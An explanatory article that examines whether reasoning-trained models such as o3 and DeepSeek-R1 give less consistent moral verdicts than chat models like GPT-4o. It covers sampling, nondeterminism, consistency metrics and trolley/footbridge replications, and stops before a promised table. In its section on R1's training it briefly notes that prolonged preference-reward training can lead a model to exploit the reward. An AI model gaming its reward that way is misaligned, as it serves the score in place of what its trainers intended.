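# Do reasoning-trained models give more variable moral judgements than generalist chat models?

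## The two kinds of model and the ways their answers can vary

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting it piece by piece, and they can give a different answer each time someone asks the same question. This variation matters more for moral questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) lists triage, content moderation and tutoring among the settings where people already use models for moral judgement.

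Suppose someone asks a model whether a nurse may lie to a dying man about his son's death, and wants a yes or a no. They ask the question ten times, each time in a new conversation with the same wording and settings. Each answer is one run. If all ten runs end in "no" and only the phrasing of the explanations differs, the variation hardly matters. If seven end in "no" and three in "yes", the model tends towards "no" on this case but has no settled verdict, and a user who asks once cannot tell whether they got the common answer or the rare one.

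Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A 2025 ranking study of six models reported less steady verdicts from two models of this kind, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but later experiments have had mixed results.

### How a model picks its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores become probabilities, a routine known as the decoder picks one token, and the whole computation starts again on the text with that token added. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the formula for the middle step:

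p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the decoder picks less probable tokens. Their worked example has four candidate tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Score 2.5 | Score 1.35 | Score 1.0 | Score −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
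| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores stay the same as the temperature changes. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so at that setting most software takes the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding). Above zero, the decoder draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator. Anyone who could fix the generator's starting value, the model's weights, the input text and the numerical conditions would get the same output again, but users of a commercial service rarely control all of these.

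Even at a high temperature, answers vary little if one option scores far above the others. Suppose a verdict depends on a single token, "yes" or "no". If "no" leads by half a point, the formula gives it a probability of 62% at a temperature of 1, and ten runs will almost always include both answers. If it leads by five points, its probability is over 99%, and still 92% at a temperature of 2. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, found this pattern in a task unrelated to morals. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rate people's ability from 1 to 5 based on a single sentence, with 20 runs of each prompt at a temperature of 1.0. Every sentence containing the word "only" received a 5 on every run, and on a subset of the items the ratings hardly varied at any temperature from 0 to 2. Their human participants gave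 more varied ratings, and they warn against treating many runs of one model as a substitute for many people.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee one answer

Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, though in theory it should give the same text every time. Horace He explained the main reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025). Computer chips round each sum to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order of addition depends on the batch's size. As traffic rises and falls, the software switches between orders, which very slightly changes each user's token scores.

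In He's test, the lab sent a large Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got back 80 different versions of the reply. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed later in the text. When the lab replaced the standard routines with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

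Expert routing can enlarge these small differences. Many large models, including DeepSeek-V3, contain specialised blocks called experts, only a few of which process each token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, a router picks 8 experts out of 256. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the token then takes a different path through the network. *IsoMoE* (2026) lists the number and type of graphics processors among the things that can change a greedy output. Another cause is prefix caching, where a server reuses stored work on the opening of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines caching with each request sent alone, which rules out any effect of other users' traffic. It also cites an earlier measurement in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

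Providers could remove much of this variation, but their models would run more slowly. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a matrix routine that works the same way at every batch size ran 63% slower than the standard one. This slowdown may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

Numerical noise affects moral verdicts most when the model is close to undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across processors, batch sizes and models, and finds that the noise has a significant effect on probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. The size of the noise was similar across models, so if one model's verdicts vary much more than another's, differences in the probabilities themselves or in the length of the replies are more likely causes than numerical noise.

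### What reasoning training adds

Both kinds of model start with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer users. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a model of each kind on the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

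The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on 1.5 million examples of prompts with suitable answers, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, fixed rules determined the score, such as a check of the final number. For creative writing and other open questions, the score came from a second model that DeepSeek had trained on examples of preferred answers. DeepSeek-V3 is a generalist chat model, meaning one that follows instructions and answers directly, without a trained reasoning phase. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Phi-4 are others.

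A reasoning-trained model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 belong here, and so does DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how such training works. DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, for which it skipped the fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format, and nothing for the quality of the reasoning in between. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

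A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training made attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

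R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the released R1, DeepSeek therefore added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a further round of fine-tuning that included ordinary chat material, and a second stage of reinforcement learning with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. These additions matter for moral questions because no rule can check the answer to a dilemma as it can check a sum. DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and another on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use can lead a model to exploit the reward. So R1 learned to reason at length on problems with a known answer, and it also does so on problems without one.

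V3 and R1 are better matched than most pairs, but their training overlaps. An internal R1 model generated the mathematics, code and logic material for V3's fine-tuning, and R1's training reused some of V3's non-reasoning examples. Because V3 has already learned from a reasoning model's output, comparing the two might understate the effect of reasoning training.

By 2026 many leading models combine both kinds of behaviour. A thinking mode is a setting that switches the reasoning phase of one and the same model on or off, or turns it up or down. Madur compared five such models, changing a single parameter in each:

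| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Mean reasoning tokens per call, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | parameter left out | on, with a budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | effort "none" | effort "medium" | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | level "minimal" | level "low" | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off | on | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off | on | 2,639 |

The last column shows that "thinking" covers very different amounts of reasoning. Claude wrote a sentence or two, while Qwen wrote several pages. Gemini's lowest thinking level still allows a little reasoning, so its "off" condition is only approximate. Some providers also restrict the temperature while thinking is on.

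Comparisons between models have thus partly become comparisons between settings of one model, and the two measure different things. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differ both in their training and in whether they write out a chain of reasoning. Turning thinking on and off in one model isolates the effect of the chain much better, but a model with its thinking off has still been trained to reason, and it may not behave like GPT-4o.

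### Four sources of difference

Answers to a moral question can differ for reasons that have little to do with one another, and the nurse's case can illustrate each.

- Between runs: the identical question, sent twice within a minute under the same settings, gets a "no" and then a "yes".
- Between wordings: "May the nurse lie?" gets a "no", and "Is it acceptable for the nurse to hide the truth?" gets a "yes".
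- Between dates: the question gets a "no" in March and a "yes" in September, after the provider has updated the model behind the same name.
- Between scenarios: the model excuses a nurse who lies to spare a dying man and condemns one who lies to cover up her own mistake.

Run-to-run variation is the difference between answers when the same prompt is run repeatedly. Prompt variation is the difference when the wording, order or labels change but the moral content does not. Scenario sensitivity is the difference between answers to different scenarios, and it may be entirely justified. Few people would want a model to give both nurses the same verdict, for example. Changes over time can come from the settings as well as the model. For instance, Anthropic has changed its recommended way of switching on Claude's thinking since Madur's runs in April 2026.

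Studies often mix these sources, because a test of wording usually contains some variation between runs too. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured both by dividing the number of distinct texts a model produced by the number of runs. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini scored 0.24 when the prompt stayed identical and 0.57 when it was rephrased or had synonyms substituted, while a small Llama model scored 0.09 and 0.27. A test of wording therefore needs identical repeats as a baseline; without them, a reader would have attributed the whole 0.57 to wording. At a temperature of 0.7, both models scored 0.99 on identical prompts alone, so rewording could hardly raise the score further. The study is small, its prompts are everyday requests such as advice on starting a vegetable garden, and its measure counts any change of phrasing as a new answer,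 so its results don't indicate how often a moral verdict flips.

### What the model has to produce

Experiments on moral judgement mostly use one of four task formats, and the choice affects how much variation they can detect. The simplest is a yes/no verdict. If a model's probability of "no" falls from 95% to 60%, most runs will still answer "no", yet a single changed token can reverse the result. A forced choice, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator, behaves in much the same way, but the model may also favour whichever option comes first. A score from 0 to 100 can show small changes, but many of them are meaningless, since few people would see a moral difference between a 70 and a 72. In a ranking, the model orders several options from most to least moral. Four options allow 24 orders and five allow 120, so two runs can easily agree on the best and worst options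 but differ somewhere in the middle. Disagreement rates from ranking tasks and yes/no tasks therefore aren't directly comparable.

Some studies collect several formats at once. Madur's prompt asked for a verdict in words, a binary judgement, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, an ethical framework from a list of six, two or three sentences of reasoning and a statement of the principle applied. The order of these fields can matter. A model that fills them in order, with its thinking switched off, commits to a verdict before it has written any reasons. If the prompt had asked for the reasons first, even a generalist chat model would have done some reasoning before it answered, which would have made it more like a reasoning-trained model. A model may also refuse, or discuss the question at length without choosing, and a researcher then has to decide whether to count such responses as a separate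 kind of answer or exclude them. If a model refuses on three runs out of ten and gives the same verdict on the other seven, it will look perfectly consistent when refusals are excluded but inconsistent when they are counted.

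## How consistency across runs is measured

Suppose a model ranks the same five options in ten separate runs, and the rankings are not all the same. To compare its consistency with another model's, a researcher has to express those differences as a number. There are several ways to do this, and two of them can disagree about which model is more consistent, even on the same set of answers.

### Agreement between rankings

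O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025), in *The Morality of Probability*, ran the ranking study of six models, with five outcomes to rank in each dilemma. A common measure of agreement among rankings like these is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings):

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of runs and n is the number of options. Each option has a total, which is the sum of its ranks over all the runs, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With ten runs and five options, the average total is 30 and the denominator of the formula is 100 × 120 = 12,000.

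| What happens over the ten runs | Rank totals of the five options | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rankings are identical | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| First and second swap in five runs | 15, 15, 30, 40, 50 | 950 | 0.95 |
| Fourth and fifth swap in five runs | 10, 20, 30, 45, 45 | 950 | 0.95 |
| First and second swap in five runs, and so do third and fourth | 15, 15, 35, 35, 50 | 900 | 0.90 |

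W is 0.95 when the top two options swap places in half the runs, so that each is ranked "most moral" equally often. It is also 0.95 when the same option always comes first and the bottom two swap places in half the runs. Because W does not distinguish these cases, readers who mainly care about the top choice also need to know how often each option came first.

Low values of W are hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of runs. If a model ranked the options at random, W would average 1/m, where m is the number of runs, which is 0.10 with ten runs but 0.33 with three.

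Another measure, Kendall's τ (tau), compares two rankings at a time:

τ = (pairs of options in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Five options make ten pairs. If two rankings differ only in the order of the top two, they agree on nine pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 0.8. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) applies this measure to nine families of models. It averages τ over all pairs of runs and rescales the result to C = 100(τ̄ + 1)/2. In the coin-flip example, 20 of the 45 pairs of runs are identical and the other 25 have a τ of 0.8, so τ̄ is 0.89 and C is 94. Random rankings score about 50, so a C of 75 is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

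In that study, the model received the options in shuffled order. If the order changed from run to run, C reflects the effects of order as well as run-to-run variation. The study also discarded invalid replies and repeated the request, so occasionally declining to rank the options would not have lowered a model's C.

### Spread over runs and spread over scenarios

A simpler approach is to take one option and calculate the standard deviation (SD) of its rank, which is roughly its typical distance from its average rank. The result depends heavily on which ranks go into the calculation. In this invented example, two models rank the same option in two scenarios, with ten runs of each:

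| | Ranks in scenario 1 | Ranks in scenario 2 | SD over runs within a scenario | SD over the two scenario averages | SD of all 20 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st five times, 3rd five times | 1st five times, 3rd five times | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 1st ten times | 3rd ten times | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Model A's rank for the option changes from run to run, while Model B's stays the same across runs and differs only between the two scenarios, perhaps for good reason. The SD of all 20 ranks is the same for both models, and averaging the runs before taking the SD over scenarios would make Model B look like the erratic one. This matters for the claim that reasoning-trained models are less consistent, because O'Doherty and colleagues also describe the two they tested, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, as more sensitive to context. Averaging also leaves some run-to-run noise. If single runs have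 an SD of 1, averages of ten runs still have an SD of about 0.32.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured the two kinds of spread separately. They told 15 models to play each of 100 characters and to answer the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological survey with ratings from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times per character, at a temperature of 0.1. The spread between the characters' average ratings gave the model's "susceptibility". The spread over the ten repeats gave its "robustness":

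R = 1 / σ̄

Here σ̄ is the SD over the ten repeats, averaged over all characters and questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness (R), about 108, while DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast were all near 3.3. This 33-fold difference comes from SDs of about 0.009 and 0.30 of a rating point. If nine of ten ratings agree and the tenth is one point away, the SD for that question is 0.32. A model would therefore score about 3.3 if this happened on nearly every question, and about 108 if it happened on one question in 34. The difference is real, but dividing by a number close to zero exaggerates it. Halving the SD from 0.4 to 0.2 adds 2.5 to R, while halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 50.

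Robustness also depends on the temperature. Suppose a model is choosing between two neighbouring ratings whose token scores differ by half a point. At a temperature of 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 62% of the time, and R is about 2. At 0.1, it does so 99.3% of the time, and R is about 12, although the model itself is unchanged. Costa and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and found that the gaps in robustness between them widened as the temperature fell, but their order stayed the same over the range tested.

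For those five models, they also calculated the spread directly from the probabilities of the six rating tokens, without repeating the question. They could do this because the prompt told the model to give its rating before its reasons. When a model reasons before it answers, the token probabilities for its rating reflect only that one chain of reasoning, and another run might produce a different chain and a different rating. Researchers therefore have to repeat the whole run to measure the spread for reasoning-trained models.

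### The reliability of a single run

For scores from 0 to 100, researchers can use Cronbach's alpha, a measure that comes from psychological testing. With repeated runs, it gives the reliability of the average score over all k runs:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − ΣV_i / V_total)

V_i is the variance (the squared SD) of the scores in run i, and V_total is the variance of the options' totals over all runs. Suppose three options score 90, 60 and 30 in one run and 80, 70 and 30 in another. The variances of the two runs are 900 and 700. The options' totals are 170, 130 and 60, with a variance of 3,100, so α = 2 × (1 − 1,600/3,100) = 0.97.

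Alpha rises with the number of runs, even if each run is as noisy as before, because the noise averages out. But most users see only one run. If the runs are equally noisy, the reliability of a single one is:

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

| Alpha over ten runs | Reliability of one run |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |

Here, even an alpha of 0.90 means that less than half the variance in a single run's scores reflects stable differences between the options. With 100 runs, a single-run reliability of only 0.30 would give an alpha of 0.98.

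Both figures also depend on how much the options differ. If the options' true scores have a variance of 400 and the run-to-run noise has a variance of 25, the reliability of one run is 400/425, or 0.94. With the same noise and closely matched options whose true scores have a variance of 25, it falls to 0.50. A dilemma with one clearly unacceptable option will therefore tend to produce a high alpha, even if the model ranks the serious candidates differently from run to run. Alpha also ignores shifts that affect every option equally, so it would be the same if one run scored everything 20 points lower.

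### Disagreement between verdicts

With yes/no answers, the most direct measure is two-run disagreement, the probability that two independent runs give different answers:

D = 1 − Σp_i²

Here p_i is the probability of answer i. If a model answers "no" to the nurse's lie 70% of the time and "yes" 30%, D = 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42. Using the answer shares from a small number of runs slightly underestimates D. If ten runs give seven "no" answers and three "yes" answers, 21 of the 45 possible pairs differ, which is 47% rather than 42%.

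Counting refusals as a third answer raises the maximum of D from 0.5 to 0.67, and raises the D of a model with seven "no" answers and three refusals from 0 to 0.42. D does not measure which answer is more common, so a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time has the same D as one with those percentages reversed.

The term "flip rate" has no fixed meaning. It can be the share of runs that depart from the model's usual verdict, the share of repeated questions that get a different answer the second time, or the share of scenarios in which at least one run breaks ranks. These can be very different for the same model:

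| Probability of the usual verdict | One run departs from it | Two runs differ | Ten runs are not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% | 40% |
| 70% | 30% | 42% | 97% |

Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's, adjusts disagreement for chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of answer pairs that disagree within the same scenario, and D_e is the share that would disagree if all the answers were shuffled across scenarios. Suppose a model says "no" in nine of ten runs on one scenario and "yes" in nine of ten runs on another. Within each scenario, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, so D_o is 0.20. Over all 20 answers, 100 of the 190 pairs differ, so D_e is 0.53 and alpha is 0.62. Now suppose the model says "no" in nine of ten runs on both scenarios. D_o is still 0.20, but D_e drops to 0.19 and alpha to −0.06. The model is as consistent as before,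 but its alpha falls because its usual verdict is now the same in both scenarios. A low Krippendorff's alpha is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing D_o.

Two-run disagreement compares runs of a single model. Krippendorff's alpha and Kendall's W measure agreement among any set of raters, which can be ten runs of one model or ten different models. High agreement between models doesn't mean that each model is consistent across runs. Suppose six models each answer "no" 60% of the time in every scenario, and a researcher runs each one many times and keeps only its majority verdict. The majority verdicts will agree perfectly, even though two runs of any one model would differ 48% of the time.

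### Retests and rewritten scenarios

Test-retest agreement is the number of matching answers divided by the number of questions asked twice. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, measured it in eight models at temperature zero, using forced choices between values such as security and benevolence. Agreement ranged from 91.7% to 98.6%. When Lee tested five variants of each dilemma, all five produced the same choice in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. Lee concludes that the models' choices vary mainly because of how a dilemma is told rather than because of random noise.

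The two figures aren't directly comparable, because five answers are less likely to all match than two. If a model's answers to a repeated question match 91.7% of the time, then with run-to-run noise alone, all five answers would still match at least about 80% of the time. The scores of 57% to 69% are lower, so Lee's conclusion still holds, but the variants account for less of the disagreement than the gap between the two figures suggests. Lee also reports that at least three of the five answers agreed in every case, but this is always true when there are only two options.

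The variants also differed in more than wording, because Lee gave each model the structure of a dilemma and told it to write a new story for each variant. The timing of the retest is unclear as well. Lee gives a gap of three to four weeks, but lists two of the models as first accessed on 9 and 10 April 2026, the last two days of the study.

### Splitting the variance

If a study repeats every question and also asks it in several wordings, a researcher can divide the total variance of the answers into three parts:

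V_total = V_item + V_wording + V_run

These correspond to scenario sensitivity, prompt variation and run-to-run variation. Suppose their variances are 80, 15 and 5, so that the dilemma accounts for 80% of the variance in a single answer. Averaging ten runs of one wording cuts only the run-to-run variance, from 5 to 0.5, and raises the dilemma's share to 84%. Averaging one run of each of ten wordings cuts both the prompt and run-to-run variances to a tenth and raises the share to 98%. If wording matters more than run-to-run noise, ten different wordings are therefore more informative than ten repeats of the same one.

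*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) splits the variance this way for ten models in 23 configurations. The models rated both courses of action in each of 20 dilemmas, always at a temperature of 1, while the wording, the rating scale and the scale's direction varied. Run-to-run noise accounted for 9.8% of the variance between forms of the question in the median configuration and 27.9% in the noisiest. These percentages appear to describe averages over four or five repeats, so noise would make up a larger share of the variance in single answers. The share of variance that came from the dilemmas, which Huang calls generalizability, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97.

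For yes/no questions, Huang compares two forms of the same decision, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports a course of action when support requires a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it requires a "no":

b = p₊ − p₋

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

Here b is the model's bias toward answering "yes", and z is its stance with that bias cancelled out. A model that answers "yes" to everything has a p₊ of 1 and a p₋ of 0, so b is 1 and z is 0. Its two-run disagreement is also 0, so it would look perfectly consistent if judged only by repeats of the same prompt, even though it both approves and disapproves of the same act.

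The choice of dilemmas affects all these measures. Huang models the probability of a verdict with a curve that, leaving out the effect of wording, is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ/s))

θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, estimated from its ratings, and s describes how gradually its verdicts change from one side to the other as θ changes. Take a model with an s of 0.2. On a clear case with a θ of 0.8, p is 98% and two runs differ 3.5% of the time. On a close case with a θ of 0.1, p is 62% and they differ 47% of the time. A test made up of clear cases would make this model look reliable, and a test made up of close ones would make it look erratic. Even with the same dilemmas, two models can differ in their disagreement rates simply because one of them finds more of the cases close.

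### A composite index and its weakness

Some studies combine the level of a score and its spread in one number. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Consistency Pipeline*, define a Moral Stability Index:

MSI = μ / (1 + σ)

Here μ is a model's mean "ethical score", on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the SD of that score. Since σ is small compared with the 1 it is added to, the index mostly follows the mean. For the model labelled DeepSeek, μ was 0.81 and σ was 0.083, which gives an MSI of 0.748. Doubling σ to 0.166 would lower the index only to about 0.695, and a drop of 0.06 in the mean would have about the same effect. GPT-4-Turbo's scores varied less, with a σ of 0.067, but its mean was 0.79 and its MSI was 0.740, so the index ranks it as less stable than DeepSeek.

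The paper's statistics leave it unclear whether the two models' spreads differ. Levene's test, which checks whether two groups have the same variance, showed no significant difference (p = 0.15), but an earlier section of the same paper gives DeepSeek an SD of 0.072 and reports a significant difference in variance (p < 0.05). The sample size is also unclear, because with roughly 500 answers per model, SDs of 0.083 and 0.067 should produce a clearly significant result. The reported test values would fit a sample of about 50 much better.

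Even with sound statistics, the comparison would provide little evidence about run-to-run variation. Jamshidi and colleagues generated 500 different prompts on subjects such as privacy and coercion, and σ appears to be the spread of scores across them. The score combines measures of a reply's language, its toxicity and its textual similarity to the prompt, rather than recording a moral verdict. The researchers report almost no correlation between the score and response time, and infer that longer reasoning does not affect a model's ethics. But the experiment held response times between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds, which leaves little time for a long chain of reasoning.

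The paper also never identifies the DeepSeek model. It describes a "reinforcement-augmented generative model", which could mean V3 or R1, since DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train both. So the result can't count as evidence for or against reasoning-trained models.

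## The trolley and footbridge replication, where the answer depends on the dilemma

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but many people who would pull the lever would not push the man. Philosophers use the pair to contrast utilitarianism, which favours whatever minimises overall harm, with deontological views, which hold that some ways of treating a person are wrong even when they save more lives.

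Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put both cases to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an early reasoning-trained model that OpenAI released in September 2024. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests per dilemma at the default settings. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and then asked only for a "yes" or "no" and the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt followed the same pattern. They sorted the replies into "yes", "no", discussion without a choice, and refusal. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the two-run disagreement, here the probability that two independent replies fall into different groups.

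| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Discussion only | Refusal | Two-run disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 0.67 |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 0.20 |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% | 0.69 |

Pfeffer and colleagues focus on the "yes" answers, which o1-mini gave far more often in both cases, and call the change a "utilitarian turn". They also suggest that the newer model uses some of its extra processing to produce "more stable answers". Greater stability would have been an improvement, since *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found an earlier ChatGPT highly inconsistent as a moral adviser. The trolley figures support the suggestion, but two o1-mini replies about the footbridge differed 69% of the time, compared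 with 20% for GPT-4o.

### Four wordings of each dilemma

Pfeffer and colleagues used one wording per dilemma and list this as a limitation. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment and then varied the prompt. He used the same version of GPT-4o and added GPT-4o-mini, a smaller generalist chat model. Because OpenAI had retired o1-mini, he replaced it with two later reasoning-trained models, o3-mini and o3.

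On 5 March 2026, he sent the original prompts 1,000 times per model and dilemma. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the trolley question 30.3% of the time and o3-mini 100% of the time, much as in the first study. The footbridge result changed more, because o3-mini refused 88.5% of the requests. Nine days later he sent 100 requests for each of these wordings:

- Original: the prompt that Pfeffer and colleagues used.
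- Reversed: the prompt asks for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No".
- Described: the prompt tells the story in full instead of referring to the dilemma by name.
- Neutral: the prompt asks whether the act is "morally permissible" instead of "Should I" do it.

The next table shows the share of "yes" answers on the trolley problem, with the two-run disagreement in brackets. The disagreement figures here and below come from the full breakdown of replies in Himmelreich's supplement.

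| Trolley | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% (0.68) | 14% (0.68) | 100% (0) | 99% (0.02) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% (0) | 88% (0.21) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| o3-mini | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| o3 | 86% (0.25) | 94% (0.11) | 94% (0.11) | 97% (0.06) |

For the footbridge, the reasoning-trained models often refused, so the table includes their refusal rates:

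| Footbridge | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% yes (0.06) | 0% yes (0) | 0% yes (0) | 0% yes (0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% yes (0.13) | 0% yes (0) | 0% yes (0) | 92% yes (0.15) |
| o3-mini | 2% yes, 86% refused (0.25) | 2% yes, 52% refused (0.52) | 71% yes, 0% refused (0.41) | 53% yes, 0% refused (0.50) |
| o3 | 5% yes, 55% refused (0.54) | 6% yes, 28% refused (0.48) | 43% yes, 30% refused (0.65) | 9% yes, 3% refused (0.22) |

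On the trolley problem, the reasoning-trained models answered "yes" at least 86% of the time under every wording, while GPT-4o's rate ranged from 14% to 100% depending on the wording. On the footbridge problem, GPT-4o never answered "yes" in 400 requests, while the reasoning-trained models' answers varied both between wordings and between runs. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning is associated with robustness on the trolley problem and with variance on the footbridge problem.

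The footbridge half of this reversal is stronger than the trolley half. On the footbridge, both reasoning-trained models had higher two-run disagreement than both generalist models on all four wordings, although with 100 requests per cell the gap between o3 and GPT-4o-mini on the neutral wording could be chance. On the trolley problem, only GPT-4o was erratic, and only on the original and reversed wordings. GPT-4o-mini was as steady as o3-mini on every wording except the reversed one, and o3 varied slightly more than GPT-4o on the described and neutral wordings. The trolley result is therefore better evidence about GPT-4o and one style of prompt than about generalist chat models as a group.

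O'Doherty and colleagues also tested o3-mini and found its rankings less consistent than those of generalist models. In Himmelreich's data, o3-mini is the steadiest of the four models on the trolley problem but among the least steady on the footbridge. A study that used only one of these dilemmas could therefore have appeared to contradict or confirm the ranking study, depending on which it used.

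### What the changes of wording changed

Himmelreich also checked for a bias toward "yes" by asking "Should I NOT pull the lever?", where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. o3-mini switched to "no" on all 100 requests, so its verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" 91 times, which reversed its verdict. Its perfect consistency on the original trolley prompt is therefore weak evidence of a settled view. However, it answered "no" at least 93% of the time on three of the four footbridge wordings, so it does not answer "yes" to everything.

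Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low "yes" rate on the original trolley prompt to safety behaviour, which he thinks the request for advice ("Should I...?") triggers. The results for the neutral wording fit this explanation, because GPT-4o almost always answered "yes" when the question was about permissibility. But the described wording also ends with "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered "yes" to it every time, so asking for advice is not enough to produce the low rate. Some of GPT-4o's replies to the original prompt were questions about which version of the problem the user meant, which a full description makes clear. The original prompt also asks for the number of deaths, while the described and neutral prompts, as Himmelreich lists them, do not, so this request might also have lowered the rate.

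The neutral wording also changes the moral question, from whether someone should act to whether the act is permissible. A person can consistently think that an act is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it, so GPT-4o-mini's jump from 0% "yes" on the described footbridge to 92% on the neutral one may not be inconsistent. The "yes" rate for o3 fell from 43% on the described footbridge to 9% on the neutral one. That change is harder to defend, because anyone who thinks that a person should push the man presumably also thinks that it is permissible.

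### Replies that give no answer

GPT-4o's two-run disagreement on the original trolley prompt was 0.72 in the session of 5 March, which overstates its moral indecision. Only 13% of pairs consisted of one "yes" and one "no". In another 60%, the replies differed because at least one gave no verdict. On the described footbridge, o3-mini never refused, so every disagreement between two of its runs was between a "yes" and a "no".

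The table below compares three ways of handling non-engagement, meaning refusals and replies that discuss the question without answering it. The rows for the original wording use the 1,000 requests from 5 March, and those for the described wording use the 100 requests from 14 March.

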